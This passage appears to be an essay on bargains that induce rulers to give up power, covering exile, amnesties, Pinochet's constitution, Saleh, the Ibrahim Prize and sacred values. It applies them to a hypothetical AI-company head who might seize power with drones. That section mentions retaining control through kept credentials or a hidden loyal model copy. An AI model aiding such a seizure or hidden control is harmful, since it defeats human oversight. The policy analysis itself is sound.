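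Even if 1998 is the right date, the cause is unclear, because governments also signed the treaty that created the ICC that year. In his draft, Krcmaric dismissed the treaty as an explanation because the court has no police and could not try anyone for crimes committed before 2002. In his book, he treats the treaty and the arrest as joint causes. That change seems reasonable, but it means the data can't show which event rulers noticed.

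The threat of prosecution may also have changed which rulers commit atrocities. If it deters cautious rulers, those who still order mass killings may be unusually reckless or committed to a cause, and might refuse exile anyway. Krcmaric tested for this with a statistical model and found no sign of it, but the test is limited because nobody can directly observe how reckless a ruler is.

Counting leader-years also doesn't distinguish rulers who refuse an offer of exile from rulers who stay because nobody is threatening them. Krcmaric accounts for wars and attempted revolts, but those are rough measures of how close a ruler is to falling. A list of actual offers, with their terms and the rulers' answers, would be much better evidence for anyone designing a bargain.

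Other researchers have doubted the argument itself. In a 2006 model, which Krcmaric discusses, the political scientist Michael Gilligan concluded that the ICC would not prolong the rule of brutal dictators. A host country could refuse a ruler asylum if it knew he would rather surrender to the court than face his enemies at home. Krcmaric replies that this works only if the host loses nothing by sheltering him, and foreign governments can penalize a host that does. He adds that, at the time of writing, no head of state had ever surrendered voluntarily to an international tribunal.

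The five- or sixfold fall in atrocities comes from comparing two periods, and much else changed between them, so it would be rash to credit the courts with all of it. The exile result is stronger in this respect because it has a second group of leaders for comparison.

### Did Taylor's arrest keep Gaddafi in Libya?

Charles Taylor's forces committed widespread atrocities in the wars in Liberia and Sierra Leone. In 2003, he gave up the Liberian presidency in return for exile in Nigeria, whose president, Olusegun Obasanjo, announced that he would not hand Taylor over to an international court. Human rights groups campaigned against the arrangement. Western governments, including some that had helped make the deal, demanded that Nigeria send Taylor to the UN-backed Special Court for Sierra Leone, and President George W. Bush refused to meet Obasanjo until Nigeria did. Nigeria gave way in 2006.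 The court later sentenced Taylor to 50 years in prison.

Obasanjo may have meant his promise to shelter Charles Taylor in 2003 and found three years later that keeping it did Nigeria more harm than good. If so, later rulers have more reason to worry than if he had lied, because choosing an honest host would not be enough to protect them.

Muammar Gaddafi faced a similar choice in 2011, as Libyan rebels marched on Tripoli. Several states offered him sanctuary if he gave up power, but he stayed and was killed. Krcmaric argues that Gaddafi had no safe exile because the ICC had issued a warrant for his arrest, powerful Western states were demanding that he face justice, and he could not trust any host to resist them. Tunisia's Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, who had not used overwhelming force against protesters, had fled abroad earlier that year.

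Taylor's fate could have changed Gaddafi's decision. Suppose Gaddafi valued exile at half the worth of power and thought he had a 20% chance of keeping power by fighting. Exile would have been the better choice only if he thought his host was more than 40% likely to keep protecting him. Knowing what happened to Taylor might have lowered his estimate from 60% to 30% and led him to stay.

But the ICC's warrant would have given Gaddafi good reason for caution even if Nigeria had kept its word. He could also have learned about broken promises from his own bargaining with the West. In 2003 he agreed to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in return for better relations, and eight years later NATO aircraft were bombing his army.

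Taylor's case also fits Krcmaric's theory poorly. He was plainly culpable, yet he accepted exile five years after Pinochet's 1998 arrest had supposedly given rulers like him reason to refuse it. Perhaps he was desperate or trusted Obasanjo. Taylor's own arrest may have given later rulers a stronger reason to refuse exile than Pinochet's did.

Fear of extradition alone does not easily explain why Gaddafi refused exile in his last weeks. Once the rebels had taken Tripoli, he had almost no chance of winning, and even a very doubtful refuge should have looked better than none. By then he may have had no safe way out. He may also have been unwilling to live as a former ruler on any terms, in which case e was close to zero and no host could have helped. Krcmaric's book reconstructs the decisions of both Gaddafi and Taylor, turning to surviving deputies for rulers who died. Taylor's arrest probably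 made Gaddafi more likely to refuse, but there is no good reason to think that the arrest was enough to cause his refusal.

### Rebel leaders with fewer places to hide

Rebel leaders face the same courts as dictators, but from a weaker position. In *The Narrowing Path*, Kim assembled data on 434 leaders of 238 rebel groups. Of these leaders, 93 went into exile at least once after the fighting began. Leaders responsible for serious abuses were more likely to flee if their home country had laws requiring it to punish war crimes, or if the ICC was investigating there. The increases were small, about 1% and 1.5% respectively in a given year.

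This is compatible with Krcmaric's finding that the threat of prosecution keeps guilty rulers at home, because rulers and rebels face different risks if they stay. A president in office commands the army and the police, so the courts he fears are abroad. A rebel may have been hoping for an amnesty from his own government, and staying home becomes more dangerous when the law forbids one.

Kim also finds that since 1998 guilty rebels have tended to avoid countries whose laws allow them to try foreigners for war crimes committed elsewhere. Rebels responsible for killing more than 50 civilians in a year avoided ICC members as well. The pattern is plausible, but the evidence is fragile. The study of destinations includes only 80 leaders, and some estimated effects are so large that they probably reflect combinations with hardly any cases. Several supporting models of who flees use 202 observations.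 With a broader definition of guilt, the result for ICC members is no longer statistically significant.

Losing a foreign refuge can lead people to settle rather than fight on. *Crumbling Safe Havens?* (Kim 2026) finds that rebel groups operating abroad are more likely to obtain an amnesty at home when they face a legal risk in the host country. Efforts to end impunity abroad may therefore increase it at home. *The Double Bind of International Justice* (Kim 2026) similarly argues that rebels have a reason to settle when the threat from foreign courts is strong and enforcement at home is weak. Closing off exile for a ruler may also be less dangerous if he has an acceptable way to stay in his country.

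### Assad and Maduro

Syria's Bashar al-Assad was for years one of Krcmaric's main examples of a ruler who would not leave. In December 2012, as rebels pushed towards Damascus, he was reportedly looking for a way out, but he decided to fight. Twelve years later the rebels reached the capital, and he fled to Moscow. Good Authority, drawing on a New York Times investigation, describes his life there as one of fine dining, luxury shopping and video games. Russia also shelters Ukraine's former president Viktor Yanukovych, and it hosted Askar Akayev of Kyrgyzstan for 16 years.

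A ruler with an appalling record can still find a comfortable exile, as Assad did in Russia. This is consistent with Krcmaric, who says only that such cases have become much rarer. Russia was a suitable host because it is outside the ICC, had fought on Assad's side, and is far harder to pressure than Nigeria.

All of this, apart from the fighting, was already true in 2012, which is a problem for the theory. If Moscow was safe enough for Assad in 2024, it was probably safe enough in 2012, so the lack of a refuge cannot be the main reason he fought for another 12 years. A simpler explanation is that he still had a fair chance of winning in 2012 and had none by December 2024. By then he also had nothing left to trade, so his departure was closer to a rescue than a bargain.

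Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela waited too long. In November 2025, with American warships in the Caribbean, President Trump told him by telephone that he could leave safely if he went soon. According to press reports, Maduro was willing to go if he and his family received a full amnesty, the United States lifted its sanctions, and the ICC dropped its case. Trump rejected most of these conditions. On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Maduro in Caracas and flew him to New York to face drug charges.

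Maduro reportedly wanted legal protection most, but Trump could provide only part of it, because an American president can drop American charges but cannot order the ICC to close a case. Maduro may also have thought, as Cédras had, that the Americans were bluffing.

His capture upsets Krcmaric's 2014 assumption that a full-scale military intervention to enforce an indictment against a sitting ruler was possible but unlikely, because such a ruler has an army to protect him. Guilty rulers therefore had good reason to stay in office. If they come to believe that a foreign power may seize them in their own capitals, staying will look more dangerous and exile deals could become easier to make. One raid on a much weaker country is not enough to establish that this will happen, and rulers with nuclear weapons have little reason to fear being seized.

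### What carries over to AI

Amin, Marcos, Duvalier, Cédras, Jammeh, Taylor and Assad were all losing when they left. Some faced an approaching hostile army, and others had lost control of the streets. Someone who controls the most capable AI systems may be winning, and the historical record contains very little about how to persuade a person in that position to give up power.

If the chief executive believes that his coup has an 80% chance of success, he won't accept a modest life in exile. Even with a perfectly reliable host, he would have to value exile at least 80% as much as total control. Abundance might make that possible for a ruler whose desires can be satisfied, because the offer could include a longer life and more wealth than any dictator ever stole. No exile deal has tested this. He would also have to be at least 80% sure that others would keep their word, and Charles Taylor,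 who accepted asylum in Nigeria in 2003, was handed over for trial in 2006.

Cédras's case suggests that a generous offer must come with a visible threat. The government would have to show the chief executive quickly that it could probably stop his drones. He might dismiss a mere warning as a bluff, and a threat that built slowly could provoke the coup.

Exile would achieve much less with the head of an AI company than with a dictator. A dictator who goes into exile leaves his soldiers, ministries and secret police behind, but the head of an AI company could still command his systems from abroad if he had kept the credentials or hidden a loyal copy. Distance would therefore not protect his successors as it did when Marcos went to Hawaii. It might not protect him either. Equatorial Guinea could shelter Jammeh from The Gambia, but a small host country might have no defence against a government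 with far better AI.

The promise of safety would also have to come from everyone who might later want to punish the chief executive. Jammeh's declaration relied on a government that was not a party to it, and Maduro's demands involved a court that Trump did not control. The chief executive might need promises from the legislature, foreign governments and rival AI companies. Any of them could press his protectors to give him up, as Bush pressed Obasanjo to give up Charles Taylor.

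Krcmaric's comparison of guilty and innocent rulers is probably the most useful evidence for this proposal. Leaders who had not committed atrocities kept accepting exile after 1998 at about the same rate as before. A chief executive who has built an army of drones but not used it is still in that group, so others can promise him safety without forgiving a massacre. The offer of a guaranteed share could stand only as long as he harms nobody, which would give him a reason not to attack.

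Voiding the deal once a coup leader kills anyone has a drawback, because he would then have a strong reason to finish the coup. Gaddafi had months to reconsider, but a coup with drones might be over before anyone could make a second offer.

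## Amnesties and privileges for rulers who stay

An exiled ruler depends on his host for protection, as Charles Taylor did in Nigeria. Some rulers avoid that risk by giving up office but staying in their own country. Their successors promise not to prosecute them, let them keep their money, and sometimes leave them a military command or a seat in parliament. This is closer than exile to what the government would offer the chief executive, who would stay in the country he could have seized.

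Amnesties and privileges at home also appeal to stronger rulers. Most of the dictators who took exile deals were losing when they left. Augusto Pinochet still commanded an undefeated army when he handed over Chile's presidency in 1990, so his case is better evidence of what might persuade a ruler who could still fight.

### The temptation to punish

Sutter (1995), in *Settling Old Scores*, applies the commitment problem to peaceful handovers of power. A handover could benefit both a regime and its opponents, but the new government may be tempted to punish the old ruler, and if he expects this, he will stay in office.

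Sutter warns that a country offering asylum may also break its promise, but finds a better solution for military governments. An army that hands power to civilians keeps its weapons, so it can take power back if the civilians break the deal.

A rough calculation suggests how small the threat can be. Suppose that punishing the old ruler is worth g to the new government, that a coup would cost it L, and that punishing him would provoke a coup with probability m. The government should leave him alone as long as

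m · L > g

If a coup would be 20 times as bad for the government as punishing a former ruler would be good, the government is better off leaving him alone whenever punishing him carries more than a 5% chance of a coup. But this protects him only while the army is willing to act on his behalf, and he could also use its loyalty to take back power.

### What Pinochet kept

Pinochet took power in a coup in 1973. In 1978, his government decreed an amnesty for political crimes committed since the coup, a period that included most of the regime's killings and disappearances. In *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy*, Albertus and Menaldo describe the much broader protections in Pinochet's 1980 constitution.

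That constitution required a plebiscite in 1988 on whether the regime's candidate should have another eight years as president. The candidate was Pinochet, and 55% of voters rejected him. The air force commander, Fernando Matthei, acknowledged the defeat to reporters before the government did, which made it much harder for Pinochet to ignore the result. A ruler with an army of robots would not depend on human commanders who could break with him in this way.

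Pinochet's regime then used its remaining time in office to strengthen its protections. Pinochet would stay as commander of the army until 1998, and an elected president could not dismiss him without the approval of a National Security Council on which the armed forces had four seats. After that he would be a senator for life, which carried immunity from prosecution. The military's budget could not fall below the previous year's, adjusted for inflation, and the military also received 10% of the state's copper revenues.

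The constitution also provided for nine appointed senators, who gave the right-wing parties a majority in the Senate until 1998. The regime designed an unusual voting system for the elected seats after studying the plebiscite results. Every district had two seats, and the leading alliance won both only if it received more than twice as many votes as the runner-up. An alliance with just over a third of the vote could therefore take half the seats. The right usually had between a third and a half of the vote, and most important changes to the constitution needed the support of at least 60% of each chamber.

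Pinochet soon showed he was willing to use the army to protect his family. When investigators looked into army payments to his son, he put troops on alert in December 1990, and soldiers in combat gear gathered in central Santiago in May 1993. The government eventually got the case closed. In Sutter's model, a military guarantee works in just this way, although here it protected Pinochet from an ordinary corruption inquiry.

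### The arrest in London

Pinochet gave up command of the army in March 1998 and took his seat in the Senate. That October, he was in London for back surgery when British police arrested him at the request of a Spanish judge, who wanted to try him for crimes that included the torture of Spanish citizens. Chile's amnesty did not bind Spain or Britain, and Britain's highest court ruled that a former head of state had no immunity from torture charges. Pinochet spent 16 months in custody, mostly in a rented house, before Britain sent him home because of ill health. Krcmaric uses the arrest as the dividing line in his study of exile.

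Chile's elected government had kept its side of the deal and even campaigned for Pinochet's return. But his protection at home was weakening too. Chilean judges had found a way around the amnesty. If a prisoner had disappeared and nobody had found the body, they treated the case as an ongoing kidnapping, which put it outside the period the amnesty covered. In 2000, a Santiago court stripped him of his immunity. He gave up his Senate seat and for a time avoided trial by pleading dementia, but in 2004 the courts found him fit to stand trial.

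A US Senate investigation also exposed Pinochet's secret bank accounts. A ruler who doubts that others will protect him has good reason to hide money, but the discovery gave his former allies on the right another reason to distance themselves from him. In 2005, Chile's Congress abolished the appointed and lifetime Senate seats and allowed presidents to dismiss military commanders. Pinochet died the following year at 91, still facing charges but never convicted.

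The guarantee failed Pinochet only in part. He had eight years of nearly complete safety and never went to prison. Albertus and Menaldo traced what happened to 13 of the regime's most senior figures, including Pinochet, and found that only one had received a prison sentence, which was four years for corruption. Several had joined the boards of large companies. The deal protected the people who negotiated it much better than those who had done the killing for them. Manuel Contreras, the head of the secret police, who is not on Albertus and Menaldo's list, died in 2015 while serving sentences of more than 500 years.

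### Saleh's return to war

Ali Abdullah Saleh had been in power for 33 years when mass protests began in Yemen in 2011. Gunmen killed about 50 protesters in one day that March, part of the army changed sides, and in June a bomb badly burned him. In November, he signed an agreement to hand power to his vice-president, Abd Rabbuh Mansur Hadi, in return for immunity. The Gulf Cooperation Council, a group of six Arab monarchies, had brokered the agreement.

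Parliament passed the immunity law in January 2012. It gave Saleh complete immunity from prosecution for his acts in office. His officials received a narrower immunity for politically motivated acts other than terrorism. Under its terms, nobody could repeal the law or challenge it in court.

Neither the agreement nor the law made Saleh leave Yemen, retire from politics or give back any money. He remained head of his party, which received half the posts in the new cabinet. His son still commanded the Republican Guard, the best-equipped part of the army, and other relatives ran other units. A UN panel of experts later estimated that he had accumulated between $32 billion and $60 billion in office. Nobody has verified those figures, but even the lower one is close to Yemen's annual output at the time.

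Hadi tried to protect himself by breaking up the family's hold on the army. He abolished the Republican Guard in December 2012, and a few months later he sent Saleh's son abroad as an ambassador. But many officers remained loyal to Saleh. Saleh allied with the Houthis, a northern rebel movement he had fought in six wars as president. The Houthis took the capital in September 2014, while units loyal to Saleh helped them or stood aside. The war that followed has killed hundreds of thousands of people, many of them through hunger and disease. In December 2017, Saleh turned against the Houthis, and they killed him two days later.

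Nobody had prosecuted him, so the promise of immunity had held. He was safe, very rich and living comfortably among his supporters, which should have been enough for a selfish ruler with satiable preferences. He probably wanted to rule again himself or to put his son in power, and in that case a larger payment would not have helped.

A more sympathetic explanation is that Saleh feared for his safety as Hadi dismantled the Saleh family's forces. Hadi had good reason to dismantle them, because they could overthrow him, but each step left Saleh less able to defend his immunity. An agreement could break down this way even if both sides sincerely wanted to keep it. Still, fear does not easily explain why Saleh helped his old enemies take the capital when he could have left the country with his money.

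Saleh's guarantors had little left to withhold from him, because he received his immunity at the start and already had his fortune. The UN Security Council froze his assets and banned him from travelling in November 2014, two months after the capital fell. An agreement that threatened these penalties from the beginning, and required him to leave politics, might have restrained him. But somebody would have had to decide whether he had broken the terms, and Hadi could hardly have judged that impartially.

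### When the old regime writes the constitution

Many rulers besides Pinochet have written the rules for their successors. Albertus and Menaldo count 122 transitions to democracy between 1800 and 2006, of which 80, or 66%, began under a constitution left by the old regime. South Africa's white rulers negotiated similar protections before the 1994 election. Their party received a place in the government for five years, and the deal protected soldiers, police officers and civil servants from being replaced. F. W. de Klerk, the outgoing president, served as a deputy to Nelson Mandela, and nobody prosecuted him.

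*Dealing with Dictators* (Albertus and Menaldo, 2014) examines whether such constitutions keep former rulers safe, looking at the last ruler before each of 113 transitions between 1875 and 2004. In 54 cases, the new democracy inherited the old regime's constitution, and five of those rulers (9%) suffered exile, prison or death within a year, compared with 14 of the other 59 (24%). The gap remained after adjustments for factors such as the country's wealth, civil war and the ruler's time in office.

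Because so few rulers were punished, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere between about 1 and 28 percentage points. The list of dictators also includes some odd cases, such as the British prime minister William Gladstone, because the data do not count Britain as a democracy until 1885. Several Scandinavian and Dutch prime ministers of that era are on it too. These prime ministers were all unlikely to end up in prison, and they all left office under inherited constitutions, which makes those constitutions look more protective than they were.

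The one-year limit leaves out later punishments as well. Pinochet and South Korea's Chun Doo-hwan both count as unpunished, though Chun, who left office in 1988, was sentenced to death for mutiny and bribery in 1996. He escaped execution. Two decades later he was living in a mansion in Seoul and playing golf, and he had repaid only about a quarter of the roughly $200 million the supreme court had ordered him to return. On the other hand, Albertus and Menaldo count exile as a punishment, so they classify Ferdinand Marcos, whom the Americans flew to safety in Hawaii, as punished.

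It is also hard to tell whether the constitutions protect anyone, because a ruler strong enough to impose one may be too strong to punish anyway. Albertus and Menaldo try to get around this by using only the differences in constitutions that they can predict from how long the country has had an organised state and whether its legislature had real power under the dictatorship. They still find the gap. But this method works only if neither factor affects a ruler's fate in any other way, and old states with strong legislatures may be less inclined to jail their former leaders. The constitutions probably help, but nobody can say by how much.

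In the same data, personalist rulers, whose regimes depend on one man more than on an army or a party, are more likely to be punished than rulers from military or single-party regimes. This fits Sutter's model, because a personalist ruler leaves behind no organisation that can threaten to return to power. It suggests that the chief executive would also be at greater risk of punishment, because the position's power would be extremely personal.

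Albertus and Menaldo give several reasons why an elected government would obey rules that its enemies wrote. Changing the rules takes a broad coalition, which is hard to assemble. When the rules are written down, everyone from the old regime can see when the government has broken one, so they know when to resist together. A government that ignores one law also makes it easier for others to ignore the rest.

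The rules still tend to weaken after the dictator who wrote them dies. According to Albertus and Menaldo, the rate at which democracies amend or replace an inherited constitution is 156% higher once the former dictator is dead. The deaths of caretaker leaders, who had held power only briefly to organise elections, made no clear difference. Economic trouble is often the final trigger for change. Chile fits this pattern only loosely. It made its main reforms in 2005, while Pinochet was still alive, but by then he was old and discredited and no longer held any command.

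### What the protections cost

These constitutions protect more people than the ruler, and the rest of the country can lose out for decades. In Albertus and Menaldo's data for the years since 1950, democracies with inherited constitutions have governments smaller by about 1.8% of national output than those of other democracies. They also spend about half a percentage point less of their output on social programmes, in figures that begin in the 1970s. When such a democracy amends its constitution, social spending rises by about 3.8 percentage points.

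These comparisons follow the same countries over time, so permanent differences such as geography cannot explain the results. But the old elite may have been powerful enough to keep taxes low under any constitution. In that case, the constitution partly reflects the elite's power and is only part of the cause of the low spending.

In 2001, Chile's right-wing alliance won 39.1% of the vote for the lower house and 47.5% of the seats. Income inequality, on a scale where 0 means that everyone earns the same and 100 that one person earns everything, rose from the low fifties when Pinochet left the presidency to above 55 a decade later. The economy grew and poverty fell in these years, but voters had far less say over taxes, the army and the voting system than the citizens of a new democracy would expect.

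Little of this cost came from Pinochet's personal comforts. His regime also had to satisfy officers, landowners and business groups, some of which had bought state companies cheaply. A chief executive whose power rested on machines would have fewer supporters to reward, so buying him off could cost the public much less. But Pinochet's supporters also defended the constitution to protect their own interests. A deal that benefits only one man is easier to break because fewer people have a reason to defend it.

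### An open payment for leaving office

In 2006 Mo Ibrahim, a Sudanese-born telecoms billionaire, launched a prize for African leaders who govern well and leave on time. *African leadership incentive* (Beard, 2006) describes the prize as, in effect, a large bribe. A winner receives $500,000 a year for ten years and then $200,000 a year for life. For the first ten years, the prize can also provide up to $200,000 a year for the winner's good causes (Center for Global Development, *Former Mozambique President Joaquim Chissano Wins the $5 Million-Plus Mo Ibrahim Prize*, 2007).

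Candidates for the Ibrahim Prize must have won office democratically, served no longer than the constitution allowed, and left within the past three years. Joaquim Chissano of Mozambique received the first award in 2007, partly for not seeking a third term. He had left office in early 2005, more than a year before the prize existed, so his case is not evidence that the money persuades leaders to leave office.

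The Mo Ibrahim Foundation has found few winners for its leadership prize. Campbell reports in *Mo Ibrahim Foundation's Indictment of African Presidential Leadership* that in 2016 the foundation again found no retiring leader who qualified. It later gave the prize to Liberia's Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, although the Council on Foreign Relations notes that critics had accused her of tolerating corruption.

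No one knows whether the prize has persuaded anyone to leave, and with so few winners it would be difficult to find out. There are good reasons to doubt that it has. If the UN panel was right about Saleh, he took at least 6,000 times as much from Yemen as the prize pays in its first ten years. A leader also can't be sure of winning, since a committee decides after he has left office. The prize avoids rewarding people for being dangerous, but the rulers it would be most useful to persuade have already disqualified themselves by governing badly.

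Still, parts of its design would be useful in a larger bargain. A private foundation pays the money, so a new president cannot win votes by cancelling it. Because the payments are annual, the payer could stop them if a former ruler tried to return to power. No one could cut off Saleh's billions in this way.

### Why some guarantees lasted

The army protected Pinochet well as long as he commanded it. His constitution kept much of its force for another seven years because the right-wing parties benefited from it and had enough seats to block most changes. Saleh's immunity also lasted, but mainly because he was too powerful to put on trial, and that power also allowed him to go back to war. Legal wording alone gave much less protection. Chilean judges reinterpreted one amnesty, and a Cambodian court later tried the Khmer Rouge leader Ieng Sary despite another.

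It would be hard to give the chief executive a military guarantee like Pinochet's. Chile's officers had their own reasons to defend the amnesty, since trials of Pinochet could easily have led to trials of them. Robots wouldn't face trial, and they would obey whoever held the credentials. The chief executive could do what Saleh did if he kept command of them, but if he gave up command, nobody with weapons would have a personal interest in protecting him.

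A ruler who stays would probably do better to share his protection with many other people. If the same constitutional clause covered both his guaranteed share and an annual dividend for every citizen, like the one in Plan A, a politician who wanted to confiscate the ruler's share would have to tamper with a rule that protected every voter's income. A determined government might still find a way to single him out, but it would meet much more resistance than if the clause protected only him.

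Any political privileges the chief executive received should end on a fixed date, as the old regime's guaranteed place in South Africa's government did after five years. Pinochet had a lifetime Senate seat, but Chile could expect to outlive him. If the chief executive's reward included several more centuries of life, his country might have to wait that long for a lifetime seat or veto to expire.

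## Why ideologues refuse material offers

An ideologue wants his doctrine to prevail, so a guaranteed share may do little for him even if he fully trusts the promise. By contrast, General Cédras, who accepted rent on three houses, and Pinochet, who accepted a seat in the Senate, wanted things a government can give.

An ideological ruler may refuse a material offer because of at least five separate obstacles, though people often explain his refusal by calling him a fanatic. His goal may need all the resources there are. It may require that other people not live as they wish, so that no division of resources could satisfy both sides. He may regard trading as betrayal, or be certain that he will win. His followers may punish him for compromising, whatever his own views. A ruler can face several of these obstacles at once, and an offer that overcomes one may make another worse.

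### Goals that need everything

The chief executive with the robots might live modestly and care only about filling the universe with as many happy minds as it can hold. Every star could power more of them, so his preferences would be linear. With an even chance of seizing power and 90% trust in the government, he would demand 56% of everything, the same share as the selfish man who wants endless copies of himself.

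Althaus and his co-authors argue in their essay on fanaticism that people with moral goals tend to want more resources than people with selfish ones. Most egoists don't care about distant galaxies, but a classical utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible total happiness, sees every unused galaxy as a waste. Fanatics probably want even more. Most people compromise and stop when they have enough, but Hitler planned a thousand-year Reich, ISIS wanted a worldwide caliphate, and communists hoped for world revolution.

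These examples are famous because the ambitions were so large, and many zealots have wanted only one country or one valley. Still, the general argument seems right. Someone who eats for his own sake gets full, but someone who feeds the hungry on principle keeps going until nobody is hungry, or indefinitely if his doctrine tells him to create new people to feed.

An ideologue of this kind may be willing to trade. He turns down a millionth of the universe because the offer is too small. But Forethought expects people whose goals are all linear to gain little from trading with one another. Easily satisfied people can leave an ideologue the distant galaxies, but if both sides want as much space as possible, one can gain a galaxy only if the other loses it.

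They could avoid this if some use of the resources served both goals. Two sets of goals are *resource-compatible* when the same stock of resources can almost fully satisfy both. Forethought gives the example of a hedonist, who cares only about bliss, and someone who cares mainly about wisdom. They could build one society whose members are very blissful and very wise, instead of dividing the universe in half.

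Suppose such a society gives each of them a fraction h of the value he would get from having everything to himself. An even split would give each of them half, so the shared society is better whenever h is above 50%. With the same chances as before, the chief executive would prefer it to a coup if h were at least 56%. That is the same threshold as for a share, but his 56% doesn't reduce anyone else's portion, so everyone else could also get 56%, or even 90%.

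Forethought doubts that linear goals will often be compatible in this way. The most efficient ways to produce bliss and wisdom probably each require a very particular use of resources, and there is little reason to expect the two uses to coincide. Goals that look alike can also conflict. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both think worship is enormously important, but they worship different deities and agree that nobody can worship both at once. Each would probably gain more by trading with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment, than with each other.

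### Goals that depend on how other people live

Annie and Bob can compromise by building separate temples, unless Annie's religion requires that nobody worship Bob's god. Althaus and his co-authors give the example of Nazi ideology, which required the elimination of all Jews. No arrangement could have satisfied both Nazis and Jews, however much land or money there was to divide.

Intolerance is different from a large appetite for resources, though the two are easily confused because many conquerors have had both. A man who wants every star except the Sun might be content to let everyone on Earth live as they please. But if he wants a single heretic dead, he may not want any stars at all, and no decent government could grant his demand even though it would require almost no resources.

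An ideologue wants, in part, for other people to behave a certain way. Wealth cannot satisfy that desire, just as it cannot satisfy a selfish ruler's wish to command. An ideologue who cares enough about how others behave will refuse a share of any size.

Strict doctrines can make this part very large. Althaus and his co-authors mention an Islamic study group in Saudi Arabia in the early 1990s, some of whose members later joined al-Qaeda. The group banned even *The Smurfs*, a children's cartoon it considered a Western plot. Others can easily live alongside a group that bans cartoons only for its own members, but the ban makes a bargain harder when the group wants it to apply to everyone. The more such a group wants to forbid, the fewer futures it can accept.

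The same essay reports a survey about wanting other people to suffer. Althaus and his co-authors questioned 3,082 adults in six countries and kept the 1,084 who passed checks for attention and honesty. They asked whether people should create hell, if it didn't exist, to punish the evil forever. They counted only respondents who agreed, said in another answer that the worst people should suffer unbearable pain forever, and thought that at least 1% of humanity deserved this. This group made up 11% to 14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19% to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

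Answers to such abstract questions are poor evidence of what anyone would do with real power, as the essay concedes. The samples came from the internet, and only 13% of the Pakistani respondents passed the checks. But the results suggest that more than a handful of people wish to see others suffer. Fully satisfying someone who meant those answers would require making other people suffer.

### Trades that feel like betrayal

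Although the Lakota Sioux are poor, they have angrily resisted offers of hundreds of millions of dollars for the Black Hills, which the United States government has claimed since 1877. Atran and Axelrod (2008), in *Reframing Sacred Values*, report that the Sioux regard their claim to the land as a claim to their identity as a people. They object to taking money for this land, but they are not demanding the whole universe and don't need anyone else to follow their religion.

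*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a *sacred value* as one that a community treats as infinitely important, so its members refuse to compare it with ordinary goods or trade it for them. The paper's explanation is that "to compare is to destroy," because some commitments consist partly in refusing to make the comparison. A mother who works out a fair price for her child has already failed as a mother, even if she decides not to sell.

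In one of their experiments, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital manager who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old called Johnny or on equipment and doctors' salaries. On a seven-point scale of outrage, readers gave him an average of 5.4 if he spent the money on the hospital and 2.5 if he saved the boy. They were also more outraged if he thought for a long time before saving Johnny, giving him about 3.4, compared with 1.5 if he saved him immediately.

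Other readers learned that Robert had only one liver and two dying boys. This time they thought better of him if he took a long time to decide, scoring him 3.2 instead of 4.4. Tetlock and colleagues call a choice between a life and money a *taboo trade-off*, and a choice between two lives a *tragic trade-off*. People despise someone for hesitating over a taboo trade-off but respect him for hesitating over a tragic one. A government that offers an ideologue money for his principles is therefore asking him to do something shameful, but asking him to weigh one principle against another may not be shameful.

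People disagree about which trades are shameful. Tetlock and colleagues also asked members of campus political groups about buying and selling votes, body organs and the right to adopt orphans. Liberals, conservatives and Marxists were outraged, but libertarians barely minded. Only 12 libertarians took part, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, a government cannot assume that an offer its economists find reasonable will seem reasonable to an ideologue.

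People can express outrage on a questionnaire without giving anything up, and Tetlock and colleagues warn that their actual choices may contradict what they say. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often give way when somebody redescribes a taboo trade-off as a routine or a tragic one. Some researchers therefore call such values "pseudosacred", meaning that people will compromise on them if offered enough. Studies of American students judging an imaginary hospital manager can't show whether people in a violent conflict would do the same.

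### Adding money to a peace deal

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Participants read hypothetical peace deals that would create two states, and every participant opposed the compromises involved.

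The researchers randomly divided each group into thirds. One third read about a deal that required a painful compromise. Another third read about the same deal with an added material benefit, and the last third read about the same deal with a symbolic concession from the other side.

| Who read it | The compromise | Material benefit added | Symbolic concession added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Recognise the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises for all wrongs done to them |
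| Students | Give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Settlers | Give up 99% of the West Bank | The United States gives Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their sacred right of return |
| Settlers | Recognise the refugees' right of return as legitimate, but admit none of them | Israelis live in peace and prosperity, free of war and terrorism | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's historic right to the land |
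| Refugees | Give up the right to return to homes in Israel | The United States and the European Union give Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | Recognise the Jewish people's right to Israel and settle only in Palestine | Palestinians live in peace and prosperity, free of Israeli violence | Israel symbolically recognises the right of return as legitimate |

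Ginges and colleagues call participants moral absolutists if they said that their people should never give up the thing in question, however great the benefit. Moral absolutists made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and around 80% of the refugees. The other participants strongly disliked the compromise but did not rule it out.

Participants who merely disliked the compromise became less hostile when the deal included money or security, as an economist would predict. The same benefits made the absolutists angrier and more disgusted, and increased their support for violent opposition. This happened among both settlers and students, and absolutist refugees reacted the same way.

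Symbolic concessions made the absolutists less hostile, even though they offered no money. Among students, the odds of intense anger and disgust fell by about half, as did the odds that a refugee would report joy on hearing of a suicide attack. Among settlers, the odds of strong support for violence fell by three-quarters, although the change in their average support was only borderline significant. Participants did not think the symbolic concessions made a deal more likely to work, so greater confidence in the deal doesn't seem to explain their softer reactions.

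The researchers assigned the deals at random, so the added benefit probably caused the extra anger, but the reason is less clear. An offer with money attached may look more serious, and people may get angrier about a compromise that seems closer to happening. The deals were also imaginary, and the researchers measured support for violence partly by asking people what their own side would do.

The experiments' biggest weakness as evidence about a bargain built on abundance is that the payments were so small. A billion dollars a year came to about $140 for each Israeli at the time, and the most direct payment to Palestinians was $1,000 a year per family. Anyone might feel insulted by so little for Jerusalem. The experiments can't show how the same people would have reacted to Plan A's dividend of $1.6 million a year per person.

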